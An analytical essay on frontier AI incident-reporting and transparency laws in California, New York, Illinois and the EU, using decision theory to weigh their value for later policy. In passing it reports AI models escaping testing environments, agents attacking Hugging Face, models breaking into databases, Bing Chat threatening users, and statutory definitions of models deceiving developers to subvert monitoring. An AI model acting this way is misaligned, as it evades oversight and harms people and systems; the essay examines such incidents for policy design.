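# The information value of frontier AI transparency and incident-reporting rules for later policy

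## The rules and the argument for their information value

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that train the most capable AI models to disclose how they manage severe risks and to notify a public authority of certain incidents. California, New York and Illinois each enacted one between September 2025 and July 2026, and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains similar duties. The state laws leave a developer largely free to train and release the models it wants, as long as it publishes a safety framework (an account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks), follows that framework and reports serious incidents.

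Supporters often argue that even a weak transparency or incident-reporting law is worth having, apart from any harm it prevents directly, because it gives the state information and gives officials practice in using it. They expect this to make later regulation better. How far anyone can check that claim depends on which of the laws have been in force, and for how long.

### The four laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), archived in the AI legislation database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk whenever they deploy a new model, and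 send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act also protects employees in safety roles who raise concerns.

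Little of what Cal OES receives becomes public quickly. SB 53 exempts both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from California's public records law. Cal OES must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual report on the incidents, but only from 1 January 2027.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act closely follows the Californian model. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of identifying them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules,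 so the office will be able to turn some of what it learns into binding requirements by itself. California's SB 53 once included a similar but narrower power, which allowed the Attorney General to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. Its sponsors gave that up, and the final text replaced it with annual recommendations to the Legislature.

Illinois went further on verification. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, a requirement that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues single out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must also report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and send the state emergency agency summaries of the risks from internal use (Illinois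 Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure duty to the state and the whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements on 1 January 2028.

The EU's AI Act, a much wider statute, requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 computing operations, must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies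 can show compliance. Its chapter on safety and security calls for a safety framework and a report to the AI Office on each covered model. The Act set its duties for these providers to start on 2 August 2025 and let the Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026. The reach of these duties is uncertain. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that on the Act's wording the duty to report may not have covered even the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, because the attack did no physical damage.

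| Law | Main duties | Time limit for incident reports | Start | Operating by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports, whistleblower protection | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework, disclosures to the state, incident reports | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | No |
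| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus an annual independent audit | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation for all; evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports for models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes |

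By early December 2026, only California and the EU had rules in operation. California's had run for eleven months and the EU's for sixteen, the last four with enforcement powers. New York and Illinois have not yet received any reports under their laws, so any information they have contributed comes from their legislatures' deliberations. There is no federal statute behind the state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but also that a consensus is emerging around published safety frameworks.

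### "Trust but verify"

The argument about information was part of SB 53 from the start. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill, and asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on what to do instead. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published that June. It starts from the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts. A government that acts early on thin evidence may choose useless or unnecessary measures, but if it waits, the harm may happen first. To ease this dilemma, the California report proposes "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules whose purpose includes producing the facts that later decisions need.

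Bommasani and colleagues call their general approach "trust but verify". They argue that developers know more about their models than anyone outside, so the state should draw on that knowledge by having them disclose their practices and the reasons for them. Outsiders should then be able to check the claims through third-party evaluation, protected whistleblowers and incident reports. The case for checking is based on history. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and energy companies did not fully share their internal findings on climate change with policymakers. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

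They describe three ways transparency helps a government in particular: in buying AI systems, in designing policy and in deciding where to spend limited enforcement effort. The argument examined here concerns policy design. They argue that officials who can see what developers do about safety can judge whether those practices bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and so whether they need to intervene further.

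SB 53 adopted the "trust" half of "trust but verify" more fully than the "verify" half. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), called the bill "very light-touch" and listed the sponsors' concessions to opponents. The sponsors dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They also dropped a requirement that developers publish full assessments of risk from internal use, and developers instead send confidential summaries to Cal OES. The remaining checks include whistleblower protection and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1 million. Much of the evidence the law generates therefore consists of developers' accounts of themselves.

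Others still defend the law in the same terms. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say that SB 53 "aims to alleviate this dilemma by generating more evidence about AI risks". They call the law a first step that will inform the stronger measures they expect to follow, including on recursive self-improvement (AI that automates its own further development). Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law* describes California as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence base for future regulation. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

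These endorsements show how widely the argument appeals, but they are weak evidence that it is true. The Carnegie writers are not independent of the idea they defend. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the first and helped write the second. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, a developer that supported SB 53, and another of the writers now works at Cal OES. Their inside knowledge is useful on how to implement the law, but they mostly describe its benefit as an aim rather than a result, as one would expect in its first year.

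### The dispute

Critics of incremental regulation see a danger in its modesty. Frontier developers are racing to build systems that many of these critics believe nobody will be able to control, and a law that mainly requires companies to publish their procedures can make the race look supervised. Legislators can say they have acted, and companies can point to their compliance. Pressure for a binding limit then falls when the critics think it most needs to rise. These critics tend to want frontier development stopped or sharply slowed, and they would consider even a well-run reporting system a poor substitute.

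Some of the better-known complaints about SB 53 resemble this charge but object that the law is too weak. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 in AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. A tougher statute would satisfy both complaints, but it might not satisfy someone who thinks that licensing the race on any terms makes it respectable.

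In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues discuss "transparency washing", a term they take from other scholars for pursuing disclosure without more substantive change. They answer that public disclosure lets journalists, researchers and civil society press for accountability alongside the government, and that a concrete plan for analysing the information and basing decisions on it can turn disclosure into progress. The first answer works for published safety frameworks, but much less well for SB 53's incident reports and internal-use summaries, which the public does not see. The value of those filings depends almost entirely on whether officials analyse them and use them to make decisions.

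Defenders of the information argument can accept the drawback that modest rules may lend respectability, and reply that the knowledge gained is worth more, because without it a stronger rule would be badly aimed or would never pass. The two sides then disagree mainly about how much the state learns, how much difference that makes later, and what the state could have had instead. The last question is easy to overlook. Settling for SB 53 gave up a lot if the realistic alternative was a law like SB 1047, but little if the alternative was no law at all.

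### Four premises

The defenders' reply holds only if four premises are all true: the rules reveal new information (new information), governments can understand it (understanding), they use it to make later policy better (use), and the improvement outweighs the downside of having settled for a modest rule (net gain).

The claim that the rules produce new information would be stronger if a filing revealed to officials an incident nobody had disclosed, or if a company published a safety framework for the first time. It would be weaker if the important incidents came to light through victims, journalists or developers' voluntary statements, and the legal reports arrived later and added nothing. Developers had room to disclose more when the rules began. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Bommasani and colleagues) gave 14 major developers average scores of 47% for openness about risks,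 31% for openness about measures to reduce them and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use. SB 53 mainly covers risks and the measures against them, so the largest gap, effects in use, is mostly outside its scope.

An agency's understanding of the filings depends on its staff, skills and routines. Officials would show understanding by asking developers informed follow-up questions, noticing when a summary leaves out something important, or comparing one company's account with another's. Unread filings would be evidence against it, as would an agency that can log a report but cannot tell whether it is serious. This premise is partly independent of the first, because an office may gain useful skills by processing filings that contain no new information.

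Use of the information is harder to establish, since a later law may copy an earlier one's wording without drawing on anything disclosed under it. Illinois modelled SB 315 on the California and New York laws and enacted it before Cal OES had issued any annual report. Its main innovation, the audit requirement, did not come from SB 53's filings either, since Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that Illinois and New York were already considering bills with annual third-party audits. Such imitation and local initiative may be useful, but they are different from learning through disclosure. Stronger evidence would be a rule whose drafters changed a definition, threshold or deadline because of what developers had reported.

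In November 2026, the Governor of California announced proposals for baseline standards, wider incident reporting and a state power to order a model's shutdown (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). State officials had consulted Cal OES in drafting them, which fits the defenders' account. But the announcement also cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments, and some of those were front-page news. The case supports the defenders only if Cal OES supplied information that the newspapers had not.

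Net gain also depends on what the modest rule displaced. Critics would have evidence if a legislator cited SB 53 as a reason to vote against something stronger, or if serious harm occurred that a stricter law would probably have stopped. Defenders would have evidence if a government tightened its rules sooner, or more sensibly, than it would have done with no law in place. California offers some evidence for the defenders. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom issued an order reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, so SB 53 evidently did not prevent stricter measures in the state that enacted it. However, alarm over rogue AI incidents prompted the order, and the same alarm might have produced it, or something stronger, without SB 53.

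### Additional information

The first premise holds only if the rules produce additional information, not just paperwork. Information is additional if it reached a government or the public because of a rule and would not otherwise have reached it by then. If K₁(t) is everything the government knows at time t with the rule in place, and K₀(t) is everything it would have known at that time without the rule, then the additional information is K₁(t) \ K₀(t), the items in K₁(t) that are not in K₀(t).

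How much new information a report provides depends on when it arrives and who receives it. If a developer reports an incident on day 3 and would have announced it voluntarily on day 30, the report provides additional information for only 27 days, but that may be very valuable if officials could act during that time. EU duties had applied to frontier developers for five months before SB 53 began, so the AI Office in Brussels may already have some of the information Cal OES receives, though it could still be new to California officials.

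The number of incident reports does not measure how much information a reporting rule adds. Suppose Cal OES received twenty reports in a year, but the companies had already described nineteen of the events on their websites. The additional information would be the twentieth report, plus any details in the other nineteen that the companies had not made public. If Cal OES received no reports, the reason could be that developers who knew they would have to report decided to go public first, in which case the rule would still have changed what the public knew. It could also be that nothing happened, that an incident fell below the legal reporting threshold, or that a company broke the law. Reports also differ greatly in importance, and a single account of a model deceiving its developer could matter more to later policy than a long list of minor failures.

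Nobody observes K₀, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance by comparing the date of a filing with the date of the first public account, or what companies published before a law with what they published after it. Each comparison has a weakness. A developer that released a safety framework late in 2025 may have done so because SB 53 was about to require one, in which case a before-and-after comparison understates the law's effect. But some of the disclosure plainly does not depend on the law. The California Legislature stated in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing such frameworks an industry practice, and that it was legislating because not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. By the Legislature's account, then, the framework duty mostly adds consistency, detail and coverage of the companies that had held back.

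## What information is worth to a later policy decision

Decision theory defines the value of information as the improvement in a decision's expected result that comes from learning something before deciding. By this measure, a report can give a government additional information and still have no value for a policy decision. For example, if Cal OES learned of an incident that nobody else had disclosed, but legislators would have passed the same bill anyway, the report would have had no value for that bill.

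### The formula

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out the measure for someone who can take a sample before choosing what to do, and in 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard wrote about the same idea under the name "information value theory". Let a be an action, θ the unknown state of the world, and z the evidence that comes in, which for a reporting law is either a warning or the lack of one. Let L(a, θ) be the loss from taking action a when the true state is θ, and let E stand for an expected value, meaning an average weighted by probability. The value of seeing the evidence before deciding is then

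V = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − E_z( minₐ E[L(a, θ) | z] )

The first term is the expected loss from the best action a government could choose given what it knows today. The second term is the average loss if the government picks the best action after seeing a report, with each possible report weighted by its probability. V is never negative for a decision-maker who draws the right conclusions, because they can always ignore the evidence.

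The value of the information, V, is zero if the government would choose the same action as before whatever the reports contained. Even alarming or scientifically important reports would then have no value for that decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer also subtract the cost of getting the evidence, and call the remainder the expected net gain. For an AI reporting law, that cost includes developers' paperwork, officials' time and any harm that occurs during the wait for reports.

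The measure is always specific to a particular decision. A published safety framework might not change any votes in Sacramento but could still affect which model a hospital buys, and the hospital's decision has its own V. Raiffa and Schlaifer make a similar point about scientific papers. A physicist may want to know the uncertainty in a measured constant to decide whether to measure it again, while an engineer wants the same figure to set a safety margin.

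Many people also think the public has a right to know about the risks it faces, even if knowing changes nothing. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, appeal to this right when they reject the idea of protecting a democratic society from information about what it consumes. That is a good reason for disclosure, but it does not support the claim that disclosure improves later laws.

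### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Legislators must choose between a light rule and a binding rule for a technology that may carry a severe hazard. They think the probability that the hazard is real is 0.2. The light rule leads to a loss of 100 if the hazard is real and no loss if it is not. The binding rule prevents the harm but leads to a loss of 15 either way.

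Without reports, the light rule has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20 and the binding rule has a loss of 15, so the binding rule is better. The light rule would be better only if the probability of the hazard fell below 15%.

Now suppose a broad reporting rule produces a warning 60% of the time when the hazard is real and 5% of the time when it is not. The chance of a warning is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16. After a warning, the probability of the hazard is 0.12 / 0.16 = 75%, and legislators choose the binding rule. Without a warning, the probability falls to 0.08 / 0.84, or about 9.5%, which is below 15%, so they choose the light rule. Their expected loss is 0.16 × 15 for the cases with a warning, plus 0.08 × 100 for the cases in which the hazard is real but no warning comes. The total is 10.4, which is 4.6 less than without the reporting rule.

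A narrow reporting rule that produces a warning in only 10% of hazardous worlds and 1% of safe ones gains legislators nothing, because they choose the binding rule whether or not a warning comes. A warning raises the probability of the hazard from 20% to about 71%. Without a warning, the probability falls only to 18.5%, still above the 15% threshold for choosing the binding rule.

| Reporting rule | Probability of hazard after silence | Choice after silence | Expected loss |
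|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% (no reports to learn from) | Binding | 15 |
| Broad (warns in 60% of hazardous worlds, 5% of safe ones) | 9.5% | Light | 10.4 |
| Narrow (10% and 1%) | 18.5% | Binding | 15 |
| Narrow, with silence taken as proof of safety | 18.5% | Light | 18.42 |

In this case, reports help by reassuring legislators who would otherwise have adopted the binding rule. A warning wouldn't change their decision, but the absence of one, if informative enough, could persuade them not to adopt the rule and save them the cost of 15. Defenders of modest rules usually imagine instead that reports will warn of danger and lead to stronger laws.

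Some of the numbers affect the value of reports far more than others. If legislators choose the binding rule after a warning and the light rule when there is no warning, they gain 17h − 12f − 5 compared with having no reports, where h is the chance of a warning when the hazard is real and f is the chance of a false alarm. With f at 5%, raising h from 60% to 70% adds 1.7, while eliminating false alarms adds only 0.6, and the reports are worth nothing until h passes about 33%. A law's reporting threshold, the severity or type of event at which the duty to report begins, therefore has a large effect on its information value. Legislators who knew the truth would adopt the binding rule only when the hazard was real, for an expected loss of 3, so no reporting system could gain them more than 12.

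The result also depends on what legislators believed at the start. The broad rule is worth most, about 7, to legislators who initially put the probability of the hazard at 15% and are undecided between the two rules. Above roughly 30% it is worth nothing, because they would choose the binding rule even after silence. Below about 1.5% it is also worth nothing, because even a warning would not persuade them to give up the light rule. Incident reports are of little use to someone already convinced that frontier developers are building systems nobody can control, or to someone sure the danger is imaginary. People therefore disagree about the information value of laws like SB 53 partly because they disagree about how likely the hazard is. Raiffa and Schlaifer warn that whether to collect costly evidence "must always depend critically on the prior distribution", meaning the beliefs held beforehand.

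### Misreading silence

Under the narrow rule, no warning arrives in 97% of cases. Legislators who took the lack of a warning as proof of safety would choose the light rule, and their expected loss would rise to 18.42, which is worse than having no reporting law. Even a small error could lead to this choice, since a year without warnings would only have to lower their estimate below 15% when the evidence justifies 18.5%.

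Casper and colleagues give the space shuttle Challenger as an example of this error. It had made nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986, and that record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Past successes are weak evidence of safety if the critical fault would seldom have shown up earlier. Similarly, months with few or no reports under an incident-reporting law are weak evidence of safety if the law leaves out most early signs of trouble or developers hold reports back.

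One precaution is to decide in advance what an absence of incident reports would mean. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend testing one's beliefs against imaginary results before any real ones arrive. They describe a bettor who gives odds of three to one that the Democrats will win an election, and then imagines learning that only 45 of 100 sampled voters support them. By the bettor's own earlier assumptions, the odds should fall to six to four in the Democrats' favour. If the bettor would instead bet heavily against them, either the earlier assumptions or the new reaction is wrong, and the bettor has to decide which.

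Before Cal OES publishes its first annual summary of incidents in 2027, California's legislators could estimate how many reports they would expect if the models were dangerous and how many if they were safe. If the two numbers are close, a short list of incidents would be little evidence that the models are safe.

### The cost of waiting

The example so far treats the reports as if they arrived immediately. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture notes hosted by the University of Cambridge, states a basic theorem that you should put off a decision to see the result of an experiment that might change it, if you lose nothing by waiting. That condition is doubtful for AI policy, because developers go on training and releasing models in the meantime.

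Suppose the light rule is in force while the reports come in, and that the hazard, if real, does harm X during the wait. The expected harm from waiting is then 0.2X. Ignoring the compliance costs that developers save during the wait, the broad rule's gain of 4.6 outweighs this harm only if X is below 23, which is less than a quarter of the 100 that the light rule risks afterwards. The narrow rule has no gain, so any harm during the wait makes it a net loss.

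Legislators could also adopt the binding rule first, collect reports while it is in force, and relax it if the reports are reassuring. This would impose compliance costs during the wait but avoid X. However, some binding rules would prevent legislators from getting the evidence they need. A ban on training more powerful models would also prevent the incidents that might have shown whether those models were dangerous, so a long period without reports would be little evidence of what would happen once the ban ended. Audits or a licensing system would interfere less, since developers would still build and use models and have incidents to report.

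### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines a closely related problem in conservation, which is whether to develop land when the development is irreversible. If the benefits of preserving the land are uncertain and people may learn more about them, waiting has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called "quasi-option value".

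OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains this with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Clearing it now can't be undone, while preserving it now leaves both choices open. In the example, keeping the forest for now and clearing it later is worth 140. Preserving it for ever is worth 320 if the forest turns out to be highly valuable, but only 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. An owner who waits can choose the better option in each case, which is worth more than committing today either to clearing the forest or to preserving it for ever. Quasi-option value is how much more waiting is worth than the better of those two commitments.

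Option value and the value of information are easy to confuse because both depend on learning. Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until evidence arrives, and the value of information is the benefit of having that evidence when choosing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the two are distinct and that, in an all-or-nothing choice, option value cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole.

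Option value can favour regulating early if the harm is harder to reverse than the rule, although people often use it to argue for delay on the grounds that rules commit money that nobody can get back. The OECD chapter points out that in climate policy, nobody can recover the money spent on cutting emissions or undo the warming that builds up while governments wait. Similarly, AI companies cannot recover what they spend on compliance, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies of it are circulating freely, but a legislature can at least repeal a law.

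The analogy with the forest has another limit. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whatever the decision-maker did, which he calls "independent learning". Governments have learned much of what they know about frontier AI this way. Bommasani and colleagues list disclosures from the spring of 2025, before California's or the EU's duties on frontier developers took effect. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and Anthropic said it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A government that had passed no law would have learned this too, so it does not count as additional information from the rules.

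### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma is the same choice without the numbers. A government that acts early may spend the 15 on a hazard that does not exist, while a government that waits may lose the 100. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, adds that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the harm by the time the evidence is available.

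The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. According to Bommasani and colleagues' summary of the Safety Report, there was already clear evidence in early 2025 of harm from scams, biased outputs, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent. For AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems, the evidence was growing but still unclear. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could arise "within the next few years". SB 53 mostly covers these less certain risks. By November 2026, some formerly hypothetical risks had been documented, according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues, because models had exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. That eases the dilemma more for hacking than for biological attacks, because a database break-in provides little evidence about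 the risk of a biological attack.

There was already a dispute over how much evidence a government should want before it acts. In 2024 seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that policymakers should adopt "highly committal" measures only for risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. All seventeen also signed a 2025 article in the journal *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, as did Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Scott Singer, who had leading roles in the California report.

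Casper and colleagues replied to the 2024 article. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but they think that setting the standard of evidence too high makes evidence harder to get, and they argue for "evidence-seeking" policies instead. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive, for example, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule is how the government gets better evidence.

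Casper and colleagues give several reasons not to simply wait for research to fill the gap. Companies choose what to disclose. In early 2023 users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are much harder to measure than others, and a government that looks only at existing evidence will neglect the ones that are hard to measure. Industries facing regulation have also often called for more research to delay it, as tobacco companies did. They also object that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. In October 2024 the article's website added a general note that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

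Casper and colleagues list fifteen process measures, including incident reporting, internal risk assessments, third-party assessments and whistleblower protection. In February 2025 they compared seven jurisdictions and found that the United States had neither incident reporting nor whistleblower protection of the kind they had in mind. SB 53 has since introduced both in California.

The two camps are now close on process rules. The California report's "trust but verify" approach includes several of the same measures. In that report, Bommasani and colleagues also say that evidence should include modelling and historical comparison as well as harms that have already happened. They argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. The remaining disagreement is about how much proof a binding rule should require.

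In the worked example, a binding rule is worth having once the hazard is more than 15% likely. A legislature that passed a binding rule only when a hazard was more likely than not would choose the light rule at 20%, with an expected loss of 20. The narrow reporting rule would help that legislature even though it would misread silence as a reason to do nothing, because the occasional warning would lower its expected loss by 1.58, to 18.42. If the legislature would otherwise have passed the binding rule, the same reporting rule and the same misreading would raise its expected loss by 3.42. Counting incident reports can't show which case applies to California, because that depends on what the legislature would have done without SB 53.

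Casper and colleagues say that the downside of process rules is often insubstantial. They call the downside of a duty to register large models practically negligible, since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is reasonable if the alternative is to do nothing, which is the comparison they make. But if a process rule replaces a binding rule that would have passed, the public loses the protection that the binding rule would have provided. Casper and colleagues also consider the opposite worry, that process rules will be a slippery slope to heavier regulation, and answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. Companies may fear that outcome, but defenders of the information argument hope for it.

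### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for evidence has another drawback that the example leaves out. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He added that by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

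*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that experience with a technology gradually makes its risks clear enough to show which controls would be desirable. But people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology as it spreads, and by the time its risks are clear, groups with an interest in keeping it as it is obstruct those controls. Frontier AI already has some such groups, including businesses that have rebuilt their work around it and investors who have paid for its data centres.

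Collingridge's point adds one more number to the example. Let q be the chance that legislators can still pass the binding rule once a warning arrives. If they cannot, the light rule stays in force and the hazard does its damage. The expected loss under the broad reporting rule is then 20 − 9.6q, which ranges from the earlier 10.4 when q = 1 to 20 when q = 0, the same as if nobody had reported anything. Starting with the reporting rule beats adopting the binding rule at the outset only if q is above about 52%. The two losses from delay also add up. If q is 80%, the gain falls from 4.6 to 2.68, and a harm of about 13 during the wait is enough to cancel it.

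A modest law could raise or lower q. It could lower q if legislators feel they have dealt with the problem, or if companies adapt to the light rule and lobby to keep it. It could raise q if the state already has the definitions, staff and legal authority that a stronger rule would need. A warning can also raise q by itself, since a frightening incident makes a binding rule easier to pass. California's experience so far fits this last possibility best, since Newsom proposed the shutdown power only after a year of widely reported incidents. But the power was still only a proposal at that point, and q concerns what a government can pass.

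## Which events the laws require developers to report

In the worked example, a reporting rule had no value to legislators unless it had a fair chance of producing a warning when the hazard was real. The law's definition of a reportable event limits that chance, because a developer can comply fully without reporting anything outside it. California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition, which excludes most events that have not yet hurt anyone.

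### California's "critical safety incident"

SB 53, whose text AGORA archives, counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury (weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model);
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
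- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, provided that this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

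Developers have to report stolen weights or a loss of control only after someone has died or been injured, and a catastrophe only after it has happened. Deception by a model is the only ground for reporting that can apply before anyone is hurt, and it applies only when several conditions are met at once. These limits fit awkwardly with the Legislature's reasons for the duty, which include keeping public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks".

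Developers must report to Cal OES within 15 days, and must warn an authority such as the police within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, but both deadlines apply only to events that already meet the definition. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected a developer to notify law enforcement immediately if, for example, it detected that its model had helped to develop a bioweapon. It is doubtful that the Act's wording requires this before the weapon has harmed someone, because help with a weapon is not yet "harm".

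The report can be brief. Cal OES's reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers may amend a report when they learn more. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES is only required to review developers' reports.

### The definitions elsewhere

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California's SB 53 does. The two later laws set a shorter deadline of 72 hours, and both also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists the same four items for a report as California's law. New York's regulator may pass reports on to the state attorney general and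 other government bodies, and must publish its own annual account from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). From January 2027, one event could therefore lead to three filings with much the same contents. The New York and Illinois filings would add little to the incident information California already receives, but they could arrive up to 12 days sooner.

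New York's legislators first passed a broader definition of a reportable event. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a "safety incident" in that version as either a known critical harm or an event suggesting that a model could cause one. Its examples include a model acting autonomously without a user's request and unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone was injured. Governor Hochul's amendments then brought the act closer to SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*).

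The wider New York definition resembles the one in SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), an "artificial intelligence safety incident" was one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of these ways:

- a model acts autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- someone steals, leaks, misuses or gains unauthorised access to its weights, or the weights escape;
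- technical or administrative controls fail critically;
- someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or enable a critical harm.

Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or other harm of comparable gravity. A developer had to notify the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of the incident, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that spends a month deciding whether its model's deception shows a material increase in risk can argue that the period has not begun.

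SB 53 had a wider definition of a reportable incident for about two months before its final amendments. Under the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025, developers would have had to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if it injured no one. They would also have had to report a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and deception by a model even if it did not demonstrate a higher catastrophic risk. Amendments printed in early September narrowed the definition on all three points. The committee's September analysis lists this among the changes that the bill's sponsors made to address opponents' concerns.

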